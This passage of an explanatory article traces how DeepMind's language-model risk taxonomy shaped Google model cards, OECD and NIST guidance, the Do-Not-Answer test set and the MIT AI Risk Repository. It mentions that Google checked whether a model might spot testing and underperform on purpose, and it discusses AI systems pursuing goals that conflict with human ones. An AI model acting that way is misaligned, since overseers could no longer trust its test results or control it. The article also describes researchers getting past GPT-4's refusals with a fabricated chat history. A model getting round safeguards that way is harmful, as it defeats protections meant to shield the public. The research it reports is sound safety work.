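
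The model cards cover more ordinary harms, and their quality has been disputed. In 2025, Fortune reported that experts had criticised Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing its safety evaluations, which appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international meetings. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It then published a six-page card, which an AI governance expert called "meager", and promised a fuller technical report.

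Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, lists results from automated tests of whether the model follows content policies, and notes that they do not come from human evaluation or red teaming. These results belong to the capability layer. They are also relative to Gemini 3 Pro, whose text safety score differs by 0.10 percentage points. This shows that little changed between the two models, but not how often either one breaks the policies. Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for its approach to evaluating content safety.

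Environmental harm also receives some attention. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* has a section called "Implementation and Sustainability", which describes the company's specialised chips and how they speed up training. Faster chips may save energy, but describing them does not measure environmental impact. Weidinger and colleagues had suggested measuring energy use as an early indicator, then studying local effects such as data centres' use of water for cooling.

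Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now lists many models that produce images, speech, music or video. The 2023 survey found few or no tests for these kinds of output.

The company's most detailed recent account concerns Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's approach on 13 October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. The report assesses the risk that people will misuse the model for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, and the risk that humans will lose control of it. Outside testers examined all three kinds of misuse, which is a step towards the independence that Weidinger and colleagues had asked for. In the weapons tests, Google also considered whether the model might recognise that it was being tested and do badly on purpose, which would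 undermine a capability test even if the developers had never seen the questions.

Harmful manipulation is the subject closest to the human interaction layer, because manipulation works only if it changes what a person thinks or does. It also has a counterpart in the 2023 list of harms. Google also monitors use after launch, but the report describes this together with enforcement against accounts, which suggests that the main aim is to catch misuse rather than to learn how the model affects ordinary users.

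Google's assessment of how AI affects AI research comes closest to a study of systemic impact. The company found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved, but was not significantly speeding up the whole process. This finding is about a workplace, and Weidinger and colleagues had allowed for systemic studies of a single institution, such as a hospital. However, Google treats the question as part of the risk of losing control of AI, whereas a study based on the 2023 list would also ask about the researchers' pay, the quality of their jobs and who benefits from any faster work.

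## How policy bodies and researchers used, extended and criticised it

By 21 November 2025, Google Scholar had recorded 1,106 citations of DeepMind's 2021 report and 668 of the shorter 2022 version. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of lists of AI risks. Among those that Google Scholar indexes, the 2021 report had the most citations. Some of the citing documents only mention the taxonomy, some reproduce its categories, and some build new work on it.

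### The OECD and NIST

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on policy, reproduced the six risk areas in a box in *AI language models* (2023). The box briefly explains each area and credits the DeepMind report, but omits the 21 individual risks and the labels "observed" and "anticipated".

OECD staff also interviewed 21 people, including three from DeepMind: Weidinger and Conor Griffin, who both worked on the taxonomy, and Alexandra Belias, who is not among its authors. Seven others, including Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google's ethical AI group, came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

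The OECD organises its policy discussion around its own ten AI Principles from 2019, not DeepMind's taxonomy. Those principles cover benefits as well as risks, so the section on people and the planet begins with what language models could do for public services, healthcare and minority languages. It then discusses environmental impact, including that of training, which DeepMind had mostly left out. The OECD quotes an estimate of 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training GPT-3. It also asks whether language models should be able to act directly, for example by sending emails or making purchases, which the taxonomy hardly covers.

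Evidence of influence is weaker for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July 2024 it published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), voluntary guidance on generative AI that lists 12 risks. The references include the 2021 report, the 2022 version and the 2023 paper on three layers of testing. However, NIST does not credit DeepMind where it introduces the 12 risks, and it describes the guidance as the product of public comments and an open working group. It also suggests an optional grouping into technical failures, misuse and effects on society, which it takes partly from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.

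Both lists cover privacy leaks, bias, hateful language, false statements, disinformation, cyberattacks, overreliance and environmental harm. This overlap does not show that NIST borrowed from DeepMind, which had compiled many of its risks from earlier research.

NIST's list of 12 risks has separate entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for abusive sexual images, for intellectual property, and for components that developers obtain from other companies. The taxonomy mentions weapons mainly in connection with computer code, and it leaves out images. It also covers surveillance, poor-quality jobs and unequal access to AI, which have no entries of their own in NIST's list, although NIST's introduction mentions labour markets and access to opportunity.

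NIST limited its list to risks that already had evidence behind them, a rule that could have excluded many of the ten risks DeepMind called "anticipated". But NIST seems to have applied the rule loosely. Its first entry covers weapons of mass destruction, even though the research described there found that language models gave would-be biological attackers little more help than a search engine did.

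### A test set built on the taxonomy

Weidinger and colleagues had called for more tests, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used the taxonomy to create one, *Do-Not-Answer*. They kept five of its six areas, divided them into 12 types of harm and about 60 specific risks, and collected 939 questions that a responsible chatbot should not simply answer. More than half of the questions concern information hazards or malicious uses.

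Wang and colleagues dropped the risk area on automation, access and the environment, saying they considered only models that handle text and cannot operate other software. This reason is puzzling, because such models also use energy and affect jobs. A more practical reason is that a chatbot cannot prevent these harms by refusing to answer a question.

GPT-4 wrote most of the questions, but it often refused when the researchers asked directly. So they gave it an invented chat history in which it had already described the kinds of question an assistant should refuse, and then asked for more examples. They filled in templates with names, religions and other details, and removed or rewrote questions that had a harmless reading, such as "How can I scare someone?", which an adult playing with a child might ask.

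The researchers put the questions to six models and judged all 5,634 responses. They generally counted a response as safe if the model refused, disputed the premise or gave general advice with a suitable warning. Meta's LLaMA-2 followed risky instructions least often, and the Chinese model ChatGLM2 followed them most often. LLaMA-2 also gave the longest responses, averaging about 146 words against 63 for GPT-4, so its good result did not come from curt refusals. Wang and colleagues also trained small models to judge the responses, and these matched GPT-4's overall results at a much lower cost.

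Turning the taxonomy into questions changed what some of its categories meant. In the 2021 report, a model can spread stereotypes without being asked to, such as by never writing a female villain. *Do-Not-Answer* tests whether a model complies when a user asks for something demeaning. A model could pass and still produce biased stories. It could also pass by refusing every request, so developers need another test to check that it still answers harmless questions.

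The dataset fills one gap in the original list. It has 67 questions on mental health crises and overreliance, and 50 in which users treat the chatbot as a person, some because they depend on it emotionally.

Other researchers then reused the dataset along with its categories. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) presents several of these categories as part of Wang and colleagues' work, with explanations that closely follow DeepMind's. Citation counts for the original report may miss this indirect influence.

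### The AI Risk Repository

The most extensive reuse of the taxonomy is the AI Risk Repository, a public database that Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Queensland and other institutions first released in 2024. The version they published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026 contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They wanted to reduce confusion over terms. For example, one author may use "privacy" to mean that a model should not leak its training data, while another uses it to mean freedom from government surveillance.

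They did not design their categories from nothing. They used a method called best-fit framework synthesis, which has four steps:

1. Choose a published taxonomy that already suits the purpose fairly well.
2. Try to place each collected risk in one of its categories.
3. Look for themes among the risks that do not fit, and add or change categories to make room for them.
4. Repeat until every relevant risk has a place.

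Slattery and colleagues started their classification of harms from the 2022 version of DeepMind's taxonomy. They chose it because it was among the most comprehensive and most cited, and because its authors had already revised it over several publications. Their supplement reprints the taxonomy's areas and risks and records each change.

In the first round, one researcher tried to sort 100 risks into the six existing categories. Many that did not fit concerned technical failures or attacks on AI systems, so the team added a seventh category. It also added entries for competition between developers and for failures of governance. After a second round of 100 risks, the team reworded several labels to cover more than language models. After a third round, which covered the remaining 577 risks then in the database, the team separated AI systems that pursue their own goals from those that only have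 dangerous abilities, because an obedient system can also be dangerous if someone misuses it.

The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues also checked which subdomains each of the 74 documents covered, so readers can see which ones the DeepMind papers left out.

| Area in the 2022 taxonomy | Domain in the repository | Subdomains absent from the 2021 and 2022 papers |
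|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Discrimination and toxicity | None |
| Information hazards | Privacy and security | Weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation | Pollution of public information and loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious uses | Malicious actors and misuse | None |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction | Loss of human agency and autonomy |
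| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Competition between developers; governance failure |
| No equivalent | AI system safety, failures and limitations | All six: conflicting goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, lack of transparency, AI welfare, and risks from several AI systems interacting |

The 2021 and 2022 papers each cover 13 of the 24 subdomains, while the average document covers eight. The comparison favours DeepMind because six of the seven domains derive from its taxonomy. A list that divided the same risks differently might look less complete only because its categories did not match. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting framework influences how risks are interpreted, and they tried to limit this effect by classifying each risk according to its author's wording. But only one person classified each risk, and nobody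 has yet tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

The repository also classifies risks by cause, using a scheme that Slattery and colleagues developed from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The scheme records whether a human or an AI system causes a risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after release. None of the risks from the 2021 and 2022 papers is classified as occurring before release, which is consistent with DeepMind's decision to leave out training. The 2023 paper includes such risks.

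### Criticisms and replies

Scope partly explains the gaps in the table. Slattery and colleagues list what the DeepMind taxonomy could not accommodate, but they chose it for its breadth and do not present the missing domain as a fault. Still, their findings are the best evidence that the taxonomy omits something important. The missing domain, their seventh, accounts for 26% of the risks in the database, and 78% of the documents cover at least part of it. Almost half of the documents discuss AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones.

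Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out capabilities that were still several years away, and AI agents have since passed that limit. The limit does not explain every gap in the taxonomy, because models in 2021 already had security weaknesses and developers already struggled to explain the models' outputs. A better defence for leaving out the lack of transparency is that it makes other harms harder to find and correct but is not itself a harm.

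In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues argue that governments have concentrated too much on speculative disasters. Most of the group worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Of the 167 academic papers they reviewed, 42.5% discussed bias and prejudice, while only two (1.2%) discussed extreme or catastrophic risks.

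This seems to contradict the repository because the two groups counted different things. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues looked at academic papers up to 2023, many of them about a single problem. Slattery and colleagues looked only at documents that classify many risks, including reports from outside academia and papers from as late as 2025. Their safety domain also includes ordinary unreliability, which Domínguez Hernández and colleagues counted separately and found in about a quarter of their papers. Both counts reflect only what people chose to write about, not how likely or serious a risk is.

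Domínguez Hernández and colleagues are also concerned about the labour and materials behind AI. They describe the mining of rare metals for computer hardware, which can damage the environment and injure workers, and poor conditions for the people who label data. These harms mostly occur far from the finished product and are easy to overlook. They direct this criticism at government initiatives, including the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, but it also applies to the 2021 taxonomy, which leaves out both subjects. They call the taxonomy's 2022 version a "notable" attempt to classify risks and used it as one of eight starting papers for part of their literature search.

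DeepMind's researchers answered part of this criticism in their 2023 list, which added data workers and environmental harm from development. But the OECD reproduced the 2021 areas, which excluded both, and Wang and colleagues built on them, so neither would have inherited the additions.

A more general objection is that a company should not define the risks of its own products. None of these authors raises it against DeepMind, but Domínguez Hernández and colleagues explain why companies and the public may see risk differently. If hiring software is racially biased, policymakers may worry about applicants' rights, while the company may worry more about its reputation. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues also argue that an analysis of AI risks must consider the power of the few firms that control the data, skills and computing.

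Company researchers have helped to set the terms of the discussion. Of the 20 most cited risk lists in the repository, five have a first author from DeepMind or Google, and Weidinger led three of those. It is harder to tell whether company ties affected what the lists contain. The 2021 taxonomy omits competition between developers, a risk that a company might prefer not to mention. But only 21% of all the documents in the repository include it, so most authors without ties to an AI company must have left it out too. The taxonomy also covers many risks that are awkward for a developer, such as worse jobs, energy use and products that exploit users' trust. The simplest explanation for most of the omissions is that Weidinger's team chose to study what a model does in use, though a group that included data labellers might well have chosen differently.

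Weidinger and colleagues also did not rank the risks by severity. This limitation is common, and the works that discuss it are not aimed at DeepMind. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and suggests that organisations consider both when allocating resources. One expert who reviewed Slattery and colleagues' risk repository asked for information on likelihood and severity because it matters for policy. Slattery and colleagues left this to future work, so their database rates neither for any of its 1,725 risks.

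A simple calculation shows why a ranking could be useful and also why it could mislead:

expected damage = probability × number of people affected × average loss

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that small harms can accumulate. Millions of biased images could reinforce a prejudice across a whole society, even if each image does little damage. To illustrate with invented figures, a scam with a 10% chance of costing 1,000 people £10,000 each has an expected damage of £1 million. A slightly biased system that is certain to cost five million people £1 each does £5 million of damage, although hardly anyone would notice their own loss. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues add that such harms are hard to measure, so a numerical ranking may favour risks that produce clear victims and good records.

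A general ranking of language model risks would have another weakness, because severity depends on the application. A hospital could use the taxonomy as a checklist and estimate these numbers for its own system, but DeepMind could not have done so for every possible use in 2021.
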